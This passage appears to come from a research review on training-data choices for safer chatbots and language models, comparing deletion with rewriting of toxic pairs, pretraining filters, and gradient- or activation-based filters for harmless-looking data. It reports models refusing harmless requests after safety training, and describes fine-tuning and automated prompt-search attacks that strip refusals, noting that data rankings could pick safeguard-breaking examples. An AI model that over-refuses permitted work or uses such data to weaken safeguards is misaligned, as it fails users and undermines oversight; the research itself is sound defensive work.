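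Preference training helped most where the classifier had missed a lot, but it did not work well without the replacements. A chatbot fine-tuned without them and then given preference training had a flag rate of 30.9% on the subtler pairs, compared with 3.2% for the full method.

Replies to harmless messages changed less, but perplexity still rose. The full method with contextual replies gave a slightly higher automatic coherence score than clean data did. In the experiment with offensive pairs, its perplexity was 6.22, compared with 4.27 for clean data and 5.31 for unfiltered data. In the other experiment, perplexity rose only from 5.46 to 6.11. No human judges compared the conversations.

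### If the classifier misses most of the toxic pairs

Cheruvu and colleagues designed Optimus to work with a poor classifier. To test this, they made their classifier miss most examples of one kind of harm but detect the other two kinds as usual. The table shows the overall flag rate after the full method with contextual replies.

| Share of that kind caught | Biased opinions | Agreement with toxic remarks | Ignored risks to the user |
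|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.6% | 46.0% | 9.8% |
| 25% | 13.9% | 37.6% | 8.3% |
| 35% | 12.9% | 28.7% | 9.6% |
| 45% | 10.4% | 28.3% | 8.2% |

They conclude that Optimus tolerates a classifier that misses 85% of one kind of harm, but the results support this only for biased opinions and ignored risks, where the flag rate stayed near or below the 13.1% of clean data. When the classifier missed 85% of the pairs that agree with toxic remarks, the most common kind of harm in the data, the flag rate was 46.0%, so the method undid less than a third of the damage. If a classifier catches most of the toxicity, the preferences learned from the toxic pairs it catches seem to carry over to some that it misses.

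The researchers also tried StarDSS, a rival method that uses a guard model to score each part of a reply, instead of deleting or rewriting anything. Training then reinforces the safe parts and suppresses the unsafe ones. The guard model was poor at detecting the subtler toxicity, and the flag rate stayed at 54.3%. One of the three training runs failed altogether, so StarDSS might do better with settings chosen for this data.

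### Is it the new reply that helps, or just more good examples?

Rewriting removes a bad reply and adds a good one. A developer might get the same benefit by deleting the bad pair and adding a good pair from elsewhere. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, separated the effect of removing bad replies from the effect of adding good ones, using harmful medical advice instead of abuse. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

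Epifano fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 6,849 pairs with bad medical advice and an equal number of harmless chats. In other runs, Epifano removed some of the bad pairs or replaced their answers with correct ones written by a language model. Another model then judged each fine-tuned model's answers to 56 questions, most of them unrelated to medicine, and counted those that were coherent but misaligned (at odds with human values).

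| Bad pairs | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All kept | 28.5% |
| A quarter deleted | 26.8% |
| A quarter deleted, correct answers to other medical questions added | 23.1% |
| A quarter corrected | 19.5% |
| Half deleted | 26.3% |
| Half corrected | 14.1% |

Deleting bad pairs hardly helped, but correcting them helped a good deal. Adding correct answers to other questions gave about half of correction's advantage over deletion. The difference between correcting the original pairs and adding answers to other questions was statistically clear in the first three training runs but not in three later ones. New wording alone did nothing useful, with a rate of 29.6% when a tenth of the bad pairs got paraphrases that kept the bad advice.

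The design slightly disadvantages deletion because every model trained for the same number of steps, so a model with less data saw some of it twice. With half the bad pairs deleted, the model still trained on bad advice about 4,600 times, compared with 3,400 times when that half was corrected instead. The experiment also left at least half of the bad advice in place, so it provides little evidence about a filter that finds nearly all of it.

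Correction also beat deletion by 5.1 percentage points with a second model, Gemma 4, and by 14.9 points with bad financial advice. Epifano mentions a more mixed result from Xiao and Aranguri, who worked with preference data. Reversing the preferences in suspect examples reduced a harmful behaviour more than removing the examples did, but only in the largest of three interventions.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, compared the two methods on safety examples. Because even fine-tuning on mathematics problems can weaken a model's refusals, they had each model generate harmful requests and respond to them, then mixed these examples into the fine-tuning data, making up 10% of the total. Typically, fewer than one in ten of the responses were unsafe. The researchers either removed the examples with unsafe responses or revised them by showing the model the request again and telling it to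 refuse.

After fine-tuning, Llama 3 gave harmful replies to 4.99% of test requests with exclusion and 0.58% with revision. Without any safety examples, the rate was 6.28%. For OLMo 2, which was already much safer, the rates were 0.55% with exclusion and 0.50% with revision, too close to show which method is better.

The Llama 3 result is large, but Fang and colleagues did more than revise replies. They also sampled the revised examples more heavily, up to half of the safety data, so the model trained on its own hardest cases far more often than they naturally occurred. Adding safety data did not always help. When its share of the training mixture grew from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's harmful replies on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%.

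### What the replacements teach

Fang and colleagues include Llama 3's offer to write a murder scene for a crime novel among their examples of failures. Revision turns this offer into a refusal, though many people would consider the request reasonable. The researchers measured harmful replies and accuracy on ordinary tasks, but not how often the models refused harmless requests.

There is some evidence that this happens elsewhere. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses to help. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), the resulting model, SafeLM, also tends to refuse harmless requests. It refused to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare and to design an advertisement for nappies. These are only two examples, chosen for a paper that presents a competing method, and other unusual features of SafeLM's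 training may have contributed to the refusals.

A classifier's false alarms also do more damage when the developer rewrites the flagged pairs than when the developer deletes them. In the earlier example of a million pairs, 95,000 of the 135,000 that the classifier flagged were harmless. Deleting those wastes data, but replacing their replies with non-sequiturs would give the model 95,000 examples of avoiding a harmless subject. If the classifier flags one dialect more than others, the model could learn to change the subject whenever someone writes in it. None of these studies tested for that. Contextual replies should reduce the risk, because the model that writes them can answer a harmless message.

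The tone of the replacement replies also matters. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote the replies in ordinary chatbot conversations to sound warmer and fine-tuned four models on them. Two of the four then complied with harmful requests more often than before. When asked how to torture someone, one gave methods and told the user, "I'm here for you every step of the way". When the researchers also rewrote the users' messages to be blunter and more sceptical, and made the replies calm the situation as well as sound warm, all four models became safer than before fine-tuning.

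Some of these figures come from a crude test that counts any response without a recognisable refusal as harmful. The safer model's answer to the torture question, that it was not sure what the user meant, was also odd. Still, the experiment gives reason to be careful with instructions to show empathy, like the one in Optimus, because empathy towards a hostile user can turn into agreement.

Every contextual replacement also reflects the tendencies of the model that wrote it. In Epifano's data, the judge still rated 14 of the 1,712 corrected answers as bad advice. That is less than 1%, but a judge can check medical advice against right answers, which don't exist for replies to an insult. When Optimus uses Llama 2 Chat both to flag pairs and to write replies, a weakness in that model can affect both steps.

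### What rewriting costs

Cheruvu and colleagues report the computing time for 22,000 pairs, 2,200 of them toxic, on two A100 processors:

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Flagging pairs | 0.38 |
| Writing contextual replies | 1.25 |
| Fine-tuning with preference training | 2.49 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, for comparison | 1.22 |

The full method takes about 4.1 hours, compared with 1.6 hours for flagging, deleting and ordinary fine-tuning. Stock replies take almost no time to insert, so using them without preference training takes about as long as deletion.

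A few extra hours matter little for a fine-tuning set of this size. But each contextual reply took about two seconds, so the same two processors would have needed about 29 years to write one for each of the roughly 450 million flagged pairs in Xu and colleagues' 1.5 billion Reddit examples. Faster hardware and smaller writing models would shorten this, but the developer would still have to generate hundreds of millions of replies.

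### When to delete

Deleting flagged pairs makes sense when there are too many to rewrite well, as in a very large pretraining collection. It is also safer than substituting a stock reply when most of the flagged pairs are probably harmless and nobody can check them, because losing an example does less harm than training the model to be evasive.

Some contexts are not worth keeping. If a pair comes from two unrelated scenes of a film, or its context is unintelligible, no reply will make it a useful example. A developer may also want to remove a context because it contains private information, which would stay in the data if only the reply were rewritten. For a model that is already as safe as OLMo 2, the comparison between exclusion and revision suggests that rewriting would add little.

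A developer who deletes unsafe pairs can still teach the model how to respond by adding good replies to other hostile messages. Epifano's results suggest that this can work even after a model has been trained on bad pairs. A short round of further training on corrected versions of those pairs reduced the models' rate of misaligned answers from 28.5% to 2.4%. Training on correct answers to different medical questions worked about as well, reducing the rate to 2.5%, while the same amount of ordinary chat reduced it only to 14.9%. The repair therefore did not require finding the original bad pairs, though Epifano did not test whether it would last through more training.

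## Should abusive text be removed before pretraining or only afterwards?

Developers now usually build a chatbot by fine-tuning a language model that has already been pretrained on a large collection of web pages, books and code. Even if the fine-tuning conversations contain no abuse, the pretraining text often contains a good deal of it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) cites an estimate that 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents score 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective API. Developers can remove such text before pretraining, or leave it in and correct the model afterwards.

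People on both sides agree that later training tends to suppress what a model learned in pretraining without erasing it. Some conclude from this that the model should never learn abuse, and others that it should learn to recognise abuse well, so that later training has something definite to suppress.

### The case for filtering first

Xu and colleagues insisted on cleaning the large pretraining set because they feared that a model would remember offensive language from it. They wrote that cleaning only the fine-tuning set, which is often clean already, would not be enough.

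Their results support this only in part. Fine-tuning the 2.7-billion-parameter Reddit model on polite conversations lowered its flag rate in the friendly contexts of ConvAI2 from 8.1% to 1.8%, without any change to the pretraining data. But it brought no improvement under provocation. This could mean that the model retained the abuse it learned in pretraining, or that neither stage had taught it how to answer a hostile person. Their experiments with filtered Reddit models don't include the comparison needed to settle the question.

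*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* addresses the same question for models that write general text. Earlier experiments had found that a final round of training on non-toxic text was among the most promising ways to reduce toxicity, so the researchers tried filtering at every stage. They used strict cut-offs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 on Perspective's scale. Even the 0.2 cut-off would delete about 26% of the samples in the pretraining collection that Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) scored for *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, although only 4% of those samples scored above 0.5.

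### Filtered models are worse at recognising abuse

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large experiment to measure the drawbacks of removing toxic text before pretraining. The researchers pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of two text collections. For some versions they removed documents above a chosen toxicity score, and for one they removed the least toxic documents instead. They then fine-tuned each model on tasks such as answering questions and spotting hate speech.

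The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. The reverse filter gave the best identification on every dataset. Filtering also hurt question answering on subjects unrelated to abuse. Average performance fell by 2.0% with a cut-off of 0.5, which kept 76% of the web collection C4, and by 2.7% with a cut-off of 0.3, which kept 61%.

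Some of that loss may come from having less data. But it also matters which documents a filter removes, since a quality filter that kept a similar share of C4, 73%, raised the average by 1.2%. Toxic text can be high quality. Books had more profanity and sexual content than the other sources, but also some of the best-written text.

Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should prioritise a model's ability to recognise toxicity, since other methods can restrain what it writes later. They did not test whether a model that recognises toxicity better is also easier to restrain.

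### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each level.

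Next, the researchers tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The simplest was an instruction to be respectful. Another was steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it writes. They looked for the direction in which activations on toxic text differ from those on harmless text, then pushed the activations the other way. They did this at three strengths in 30 of the model's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of a text. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on instructions and answers, and the kind of preference training that Optimus uses.

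They tested each model by having it continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and used Perspective to rate the continuations from 0 to 100. The loss in the last two columns is the logarithm of perplexity on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means the treatment damaged the model more.

| Treatment | Toxigen: C4 only | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity: C4 only | Real Toxicity: 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 only | Loss: 10% 4chan |
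|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

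Without treatment, the model whose training data included 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on C4, as expected. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the C4-only model. With steering, its toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then climbed again but stayed below the C4-only model's. Li and colleagues treat 10% as the best share for this small model and tell developers to find their own by experiment.

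Comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates the advantage of the one trained with 4chan data, because medium and strong steering also damaged it more. Strong steering raised its perplexity from about 14 to about 25 (a loss of 3.23). It is fairer to compare the models at similar losses, such as the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85) and the C4 model under strong steering (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is far less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, it is clearly less toxic than the C4 model on both collections, and its loss barely rises.

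The researchers also attacked the models with a program that searches for prompts likely to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded on 92 of 200 prompts against the C4 model and 77 of 200 against the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why might toxic data help?

Li and colleagues' explanation begins with a shortage of room. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores several of them in overlapping directions. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

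Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a direction vector of length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a cosine of 0.8 with the direction for a harmless subject such as anatomy. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from anatomy, which makes the model worse at writing about that subject. If the cosine is only 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large. On this theory, a concept that is rare in the training data has a direction that is poorly separated from others, so if toxicity is rare, removing it also damages the concepts with similar directions.

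The researchers tested the idea in a toy network that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions. The average entanglement in such a network must be at least 0.43 for geometric reasons, and in practice it was about 0.8. A pattern that was rare in the data was more entangled than the others, but its entanglement fell towards theirs as the researchers added examples of it.

The evidence from Olmo is less direct. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of each attention head to distinguish toxic from harmless Toxigen texts. The heads of the model with 25% 4chan data did better on average, but only by about one percentage point. The difference was larger among the best heads, which are the ones used for steering. This shows that toxicity became easier to detect inside the model, but not that it became less entangled with other concepts, which the researchers measured only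 in the toy network. The losses in the table also fit the theory poorly, because a better separated direction should allow stronger steering with less damage, yet the 4chan model was damaged more at medium and strong settings. The same nominal steering strength may have had a larger effect on that model.

The baseline also matters, because C4 has already been through a word-list filter. The experiment therefore compares filtered web text with filtered web text plus a large amount of 4chan text. Ordinary unfiltered web text lies somewhere between the two, and its abuse is scattered over many kinds of page. The results give a reason to doubt that the cleanest pretraining data makes the safest model, but a developer cannot use them to predict the effect of switching off their own filter.

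### Rewriting and labelling the pretraining text

Developers can also keep abusive text and label it, as Prabhumoye and colleagues did. In one version they added each sample's toxicity score, and in another they put a sentence in front to mark the text as toxic or non-toxic. When using the model, the developer starts the prompt with the label for harmless text. When Li and colleagues tried both versions, toxicity on Toxigen fell to 22.0 and 19.0, about half the level of the untreated C4 model, but toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts hardly changed.

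Pratyush Maini, Sachin Goyal and colleagues combined labels with filtering and rewriting in *Safety Pretraining*, the project that produced SafeLM. They gave every web text a harm score from 0 to 5, taking the higher of two classifiers' scores so as to miss as little as possible. Then they pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on increasingly elaborate versions of the data:

1. Only texts with a score of 0.
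2. The same, plus rewritten versions of texts that scored 1 to 3. A caption for a photograph of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong.
3. The same, plus conversations based on texts that scored 4 or 5, in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives its reasons.
4. The same, plus articles that turn those refusals into moral lessons.
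5. The same, plus tags. Here the researchers marked unsafe passages with a special token, inserted at random points that make up 5% of the passage.

The researchers fine-tuned each model to chat and to refuse harmful requests. Every model in their main comparison then refused nearly all such requests. To test how durable the refusals were, they fine-tuned the models again on school mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training, and measured the attack success rate.

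| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten texts | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| Plus tags | about 8% |

Filtering alone was slightly worse than no filtering. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe material can't learn how to respond to it, as Xu and colleagues feared for chatbots. The five-point difference is the weakest evidence in the table, since the safest texts are also a smaller and narrower collection. The later steps made a much larger difference. Timing also mattered. When the researchers introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

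The project's claims about helpfulness are less consistent. In its introduction, *Safety Pretraining* reports a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests, but its results section reports no such rise on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

A developer could also add good examples and leave the rest of the data unfiltered. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes mixing synthetic text into the usual pretraining data to improve a model's later behaviour. The researchers found that this complements safety training and has only a marginal effect on general ability. They see no obvious need to filter the rest of the data for this purpose.

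### Removing knowledge and removing behaviour

Filtering before pretraining has worked very well for material related to biological weapons. For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed such material before pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the subject and as well as unfiltered models on everything else. Fine-tuning them on the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, still did not teach it to them. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

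O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this apparent conflict with Maini and colleagues and with Li and colleagues arises because the studies removed different kinds of content. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that is never trained on them can't infer it. Toxicity, or a readiness to help with harmful requests, is a tendency. A model needs no particular fact to insult somebody, and it can pick up the tendency from almost any text.

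O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of Maini and colleagues' models. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and they produced the unwanted behaviour when a prompt contained several examples of it. This makes the distinction between removing knowledge and removing a tendency more plausible, but O'Brien and colleagues offer it as speculation. The studies differ in model size, filters and attacks, and none removed both a body of knowledge and a tendency from the same model.

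The filtered models could still use information removed from their training data if a user pasted it into the prompt. This limit matters for chatbots because even one trained without insults would still receive them from users.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. If an article about genetically modified crops mentions hepatitis vaccines in one sentence, a document filter has to keep or delete the whole article, while a token filter removes only the medical words.

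One study tested two ways of removing medical tokens. Loss masking lets the model read the medical words but never rewards it for predicting them. Full removal also replaces those words with a placeholder. With full removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with a seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about a thirtieth for document filtering. Full removal and document filtering both became more effective as the models grew.

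Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text before pretraining can make a model better at recognising medical questions, whereas the filtered models of Longpre and colleagues had trouble recognising abuse. Rathi and Radford taught their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with full token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model learned the rule badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

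The result may not apply to abuse, because their explanation depends on unfamiliar vocabulary. A filtered model can recognise medical vocabulary because it is unfamiliar, so to refuse, the model only has to distinguish words it has learned from words it hasn't. Abuse mostly consists of familiar words. For example, "I agree" is harmless after most remarks but unsafe after a cruel one, and a filter for single tokens could not remove only the unsafe uses.

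Loss masking might still suit conversations. It is less drastic than deleting the pair, since a model could read an insult in the context without learning to write one. Rathi and Radford did not try this with toxic text, and masking alone would not teach the model a good reply.

### What developers do now

Most large developers do some filtering before pretraining, but their published descriptions are vague. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues looked at several companies' statements and found none that explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) sorts the known methods into lists of banned websites, lists of banned words, and classifiers. Llama 3's developers, for instance, left out pages from blacklisted addresses, but this method doesn't remove abuse on ordinary websites. DeepMind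 filtered the data for Gopher, an earlier model, with Google's SafeSearch, which mainly catches pornography.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a more detailed recent example. Beam is an open model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Before pretraining, the company removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content, along with sensitive personal information. Nearly all the work on how Beam should respond to harmful requests came after pretraining. The company plans to filter for individual kinds of harm in future models.

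That later work is more like rewriting replies than filtering. Some of the fine-tuning conversations already contain harmful material in their earlier turns, and the model trains only on the last reply, in which the assistant changes course and declines to go further. Then, during reinforcement learning, a judge model rewarded Beam's safety model for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. After this training, the model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Both increases were partly reversed when Reflection AI merged it with the model that had learned coding and reasoning.

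On Reflection AI's own test, the finished Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The company did not publish a version of Beam pretrained without the filter, so the filter's effect can't be separated from that of the rest of the process.

### Which results apply to conversation?

Of the researchers discussed here, only Xu and colleagues filtered a pretraining set made of conversations and then measured replies. The others worked mainly with web text, and most tested something simpler than a chat. Longpre and colleagues tested classification, question answering and prompt continuation. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to chat and relied largely on multiple-choice questions. Their result should still apply to chatbots, because a model that never learned a fact will also lack it in a chat, unless the user supplies it.

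Li and colleagues' result is harder to apply to dialogue models. Their 4chan data came from forum discussions, but the models continued passages of text and did not answer a person. The preference-trained models are the closest to a modern chatbot, and adding 4chan data lowered their toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts from 29.7 to 13.0. With ordinary fine-tuning, the difference was only about two points, so a developer who planned to stop there would accept a more toxic base model for very little benefit. All the models had about a billion parameters, and the best amount of 4chan data could be quite different, or zero, for a model hundreds of times larger.

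Maini and colleagues tested chat models with harmful requests, not with insults or remarks that invite agreement, but their finding fits the dialogue experiments well. Deleting unsafe text gave little or no protection, while replacing it with a good response gave a lot, as it did when Cheruvu and colleagues rewrote the replies in toxic pairs. A developer who wants a chatbot to cope with hostile users therefore has better evidence for adding good responses, at either stage, than for removing all abuse from pretraining.

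## Can pairs that look harmless make a model less safe?

Yes, fine-tuning a model on ordinary pairs of instructions and answers can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when nothing in the data is abusive or dangerous. A small share of the pairs seems to cause most of this effect. Filters based on a pair's wording often miss these pairs, so researchers have built filters that estimate how training on a pair would change the model.

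### A hundred ordinary examples

Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that models became less safe after fine-tuning on the instruction collections Alpaca and Dolly, and Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) credit them with the discovery in *Follow the Gradient*. In *DataShield*, Llama 3.1 answered 11.0% of the harmful requests in one test before fine-tuning and 61.8% after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples from Alpaca.

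In *What's in Your "Safe" Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) ranked ordinary examples by how much each seemed likely to weaken a model's refusals, then fine-tuned a model on only the top 100. The model then complied with more than 70% of harmful test requests. Reddy and colleagues report a rate of 13% with 100 examples drawn at random. The top 100 examples contained nothing harmful, and many were lists, bullet points or maths questions.

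This experiment shows that the ranking can find examples that make a model less safe when it trains only on them. But a developer who wants to filter needs to know how safe the model will be after training on everything except those examples. The remaining data might do the same damage more slowly, just as a new stock phrase became the most common reply each time Li, Monroe and Jurafsky deleted the old one.

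An attacker could also use the ranking to pick harmless-looking training data that breaks a model's safeguards. The full paper, *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), therefore covers only four models, all of which also have a public version without safety training, so anyone who wanted an unsafe version could already get one.

### What a gradient is

For each pair, the training program calculates how a tiny change in each of the model's parameters would affect the probability of the recorded reply. These numbers, one per parameter, are the pair's gradient. Training on the pair uses the gradient to adjust the parameters slightly so that the reply becomes more probable. Two pairs with similar gradients change the model in similar ways, even if they share no words.

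He and colleagues compare each pair with two reference gradients. The first, g_harm, is the average gradient of harmful requests paired with answers that comply. The second, g_safe, is the average for the same requests paired with refusals. If g(z) is the gradient of a training pair z, its score is

score(z) = ⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g_harm = (1, 0) and g_safe = (0, 1).

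| Gradient of the pair | Match with g_harm | Match with g_safe | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | remove |
| (0.2, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.7 | keep |

The subtraction cancels whatever the harmful answers and the refusals have in common, such as the subject of the request. A pair at (0.6, 0.6) matches both equally and scores 0.

He et al. used only the first ten tokens of each reply, which usually determine whether the model helps or refuses. But *DataShield* argues that the part of an ordinary answer that weakens safety often comes later.

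The LESS method also looks for training examples whose gradients are similar to those of a small target set. Jiao and colleagues found that it picked out planted unsafe examples better than a safety classifier did.

### When neutral words hide the signal

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, used similar methods to trace unsafe replies back to the training examples behind them. Only 97 of the 41,797 examples in one training set were unsafe (0.23%), and 65 of the 41,759 in another (0.16%). A random sample of 100 examples from the first set would contain at least one unsafe example only about a fifth of the time.

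Most of the words in an unsafe reply are harmless, including common words like "the" and "and", and the reply may also contain harmless facts. These words contribute to the reply's gradient too, so a filter may pick out training examples that share only its style or subject. The latest version of *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* proposes a way to reduce the contribution of neutral words in the training examples and the unsafe targets. With this change, the method was better than the leading alternatives, most of which were moderation classifiers, at finding gender-biased data and data that teaches a model to comply with harmful requests.

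The evidence about the safety of the retrained models is weaker. In the 2025 version, Pan and colleagues tested them on only 30 prompts in one experiment and 20 in the other, so one changed answer moves the result by three to five percentage points. They were also looking for training examples that were openly unsafe, unlike the lists and maths questions that He and colleagues found.

Coalson, Bae and colleagues had a similar problem with influence functions, an older method that is related to gradient similarity but needs more compute. In *IF-GUIDE*, they found that the standard version was ineffective at finding harmful training records, so they switched to scoring individual tokens.

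### Comparing pairs with a trait

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training pair counted slightly more. If φ measures the behaviour and L(z) is the training loss on pair z, the estimate is

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Without H⁻¹, this is an inner product of two gradients, much as before. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. In directions where it curves sharply, the rest of the data keeps one pair from moving the parameters far, so H⁻¹ reduces that pair's estimated influence.

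The behaviour φ is often the probability of one particular bad reply, so the problem of neutral words arises again. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks, privacy and free speech. The standard influence function traced this reply to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food.

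Kowal and colleagues developed Concept Influence, which traces a trait, rather than a single reply, back to the training data. Researchers first find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and the method then estimates how far each training pair pushes the model in that direction. For the same reply about revenge, it identified data about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

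They also tried two shortcuts that need no gradients. The Vector Filter measures how strongly a training pair activates the direction. Projection Difference subtracts from that measurement the activation of the reply the model would have given, because a pair that only repeats what the model already does teaches it little.

The researchers first tested these methods on four sets of training examples, each half good and half bad. The bad halves consisted of misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and maths solutions with mistakes. Concept Influence did better than the standard influence function on all four. The Vector Filter did well on opinions and medical advice, but sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which don't resemble evil even if training on them can make a model worse.

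They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people. A language model rated the fine-tuned model's responses for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Multi-turn conversation score | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38 | 0.5 |
| All conversations | 67 | 2.3 |
| Safest 5%, chosen by the Vector Filter | 67 | 0.8 |

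The simplest method worked best here, and deleting 95% of the data did not lower the conversation score. The model learned to follow instructions from a small fraction of the examples, so the developer could filter strictly with little loss.

The rise in evil was small to begin with, less than two points out of 100. Part of the improvement could come from training on less data, since the base model had the lowest score of all. Also, 2–3% of OpenAssistant is toxic, so an ordinary toxicity filter might have removed some of the same examples.

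### Measuring compliance

*DataShield* measures a different trait, the tendency to comply. It first examines why ordinary data weakens refusals. A model might stop recognising that a request is harmful, or it might recognise the harm and answer anyway. To test this, the paper compares Llama 3's activations before and after fine-tuning on ordinary data. After fine-tuning, harmful and harmless requests still produced clearly different activations, but harmful requests pushed the activations much further in the direction associated with complying.

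This explanation is plausible, since almost every example in an instruction collection shows an assistant doing what the user asked. But the researchers also saw a slight shift towards treating harmful requests as harmless, so they can't rule out that both changes contribute.

To find the compliance direction, the researchers took 100 harmful requests, each with one answer that complied and one that refused. They averaged the model's activations over each group of answers and subtracted the second average from the first. They did this in the layer of the network where the two groups were easiest to tell apart, which was layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5. If v is the resulting direction, h(y′) the average activation for the recorded reply and h(y) that for the model's own reply, the pair's score is

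shift = (h(y′) − h(y)) · v

Suppose the recorded reply scores 0.9 along the compliance direction and the model's own reply scores 0.2. The shift is 0.7, so training on this pair should make the model more compliant. If both replies score 0.9, the shift is 0.

This is the same calculation as Projection Difference, with compliance in place of evil. To avoid generating a reply for every pair, the researchers use the activation at the end of the prompt instead of h(y). They checked this shortcut by comparing the average shifts of several datasets with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the replies were, and found a correlation above 0.9 for all three models. This supports using the shortcut to compare whole datasets, but doesn't show how accurately the shortcut ranks individual pairs.

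The main filtering experiment started with 10,000 examples from Alpaca, removed the 20% with the highest scores and fine-tuned three models on the rest. The table gives the attack success rate on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests.

| Filter | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.0% | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| No filter | 61.8% | 23.8% | 61.8% |
| He and colleagues' rule | 52.0% | 17.8% | 60.3% |
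| SEAL | 42.5% | 16.3% | 43.8% |
| Layer-aware filter | 39.5% | 15.0% | 34.8% |
| DataShield | 32.5% | 14.3% | 26.8% |

SEAL trains a separate program to rank the data and, like Shen and colleagues' search for weights, adjusts that program according to how well a trained model performs. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025), the closest alternative, also compares activations, but it chooses which layers to use by altering them one at a time and observing whether the model refuses more or less.

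DataShield did best with all three models, undoing more than half of the damage to Llama 3.1 and about two-thirds of the damage to Qwen2.5. Llama 3 showed much less damage on this test, but without filtering, its attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 3.5% to 21.5%.

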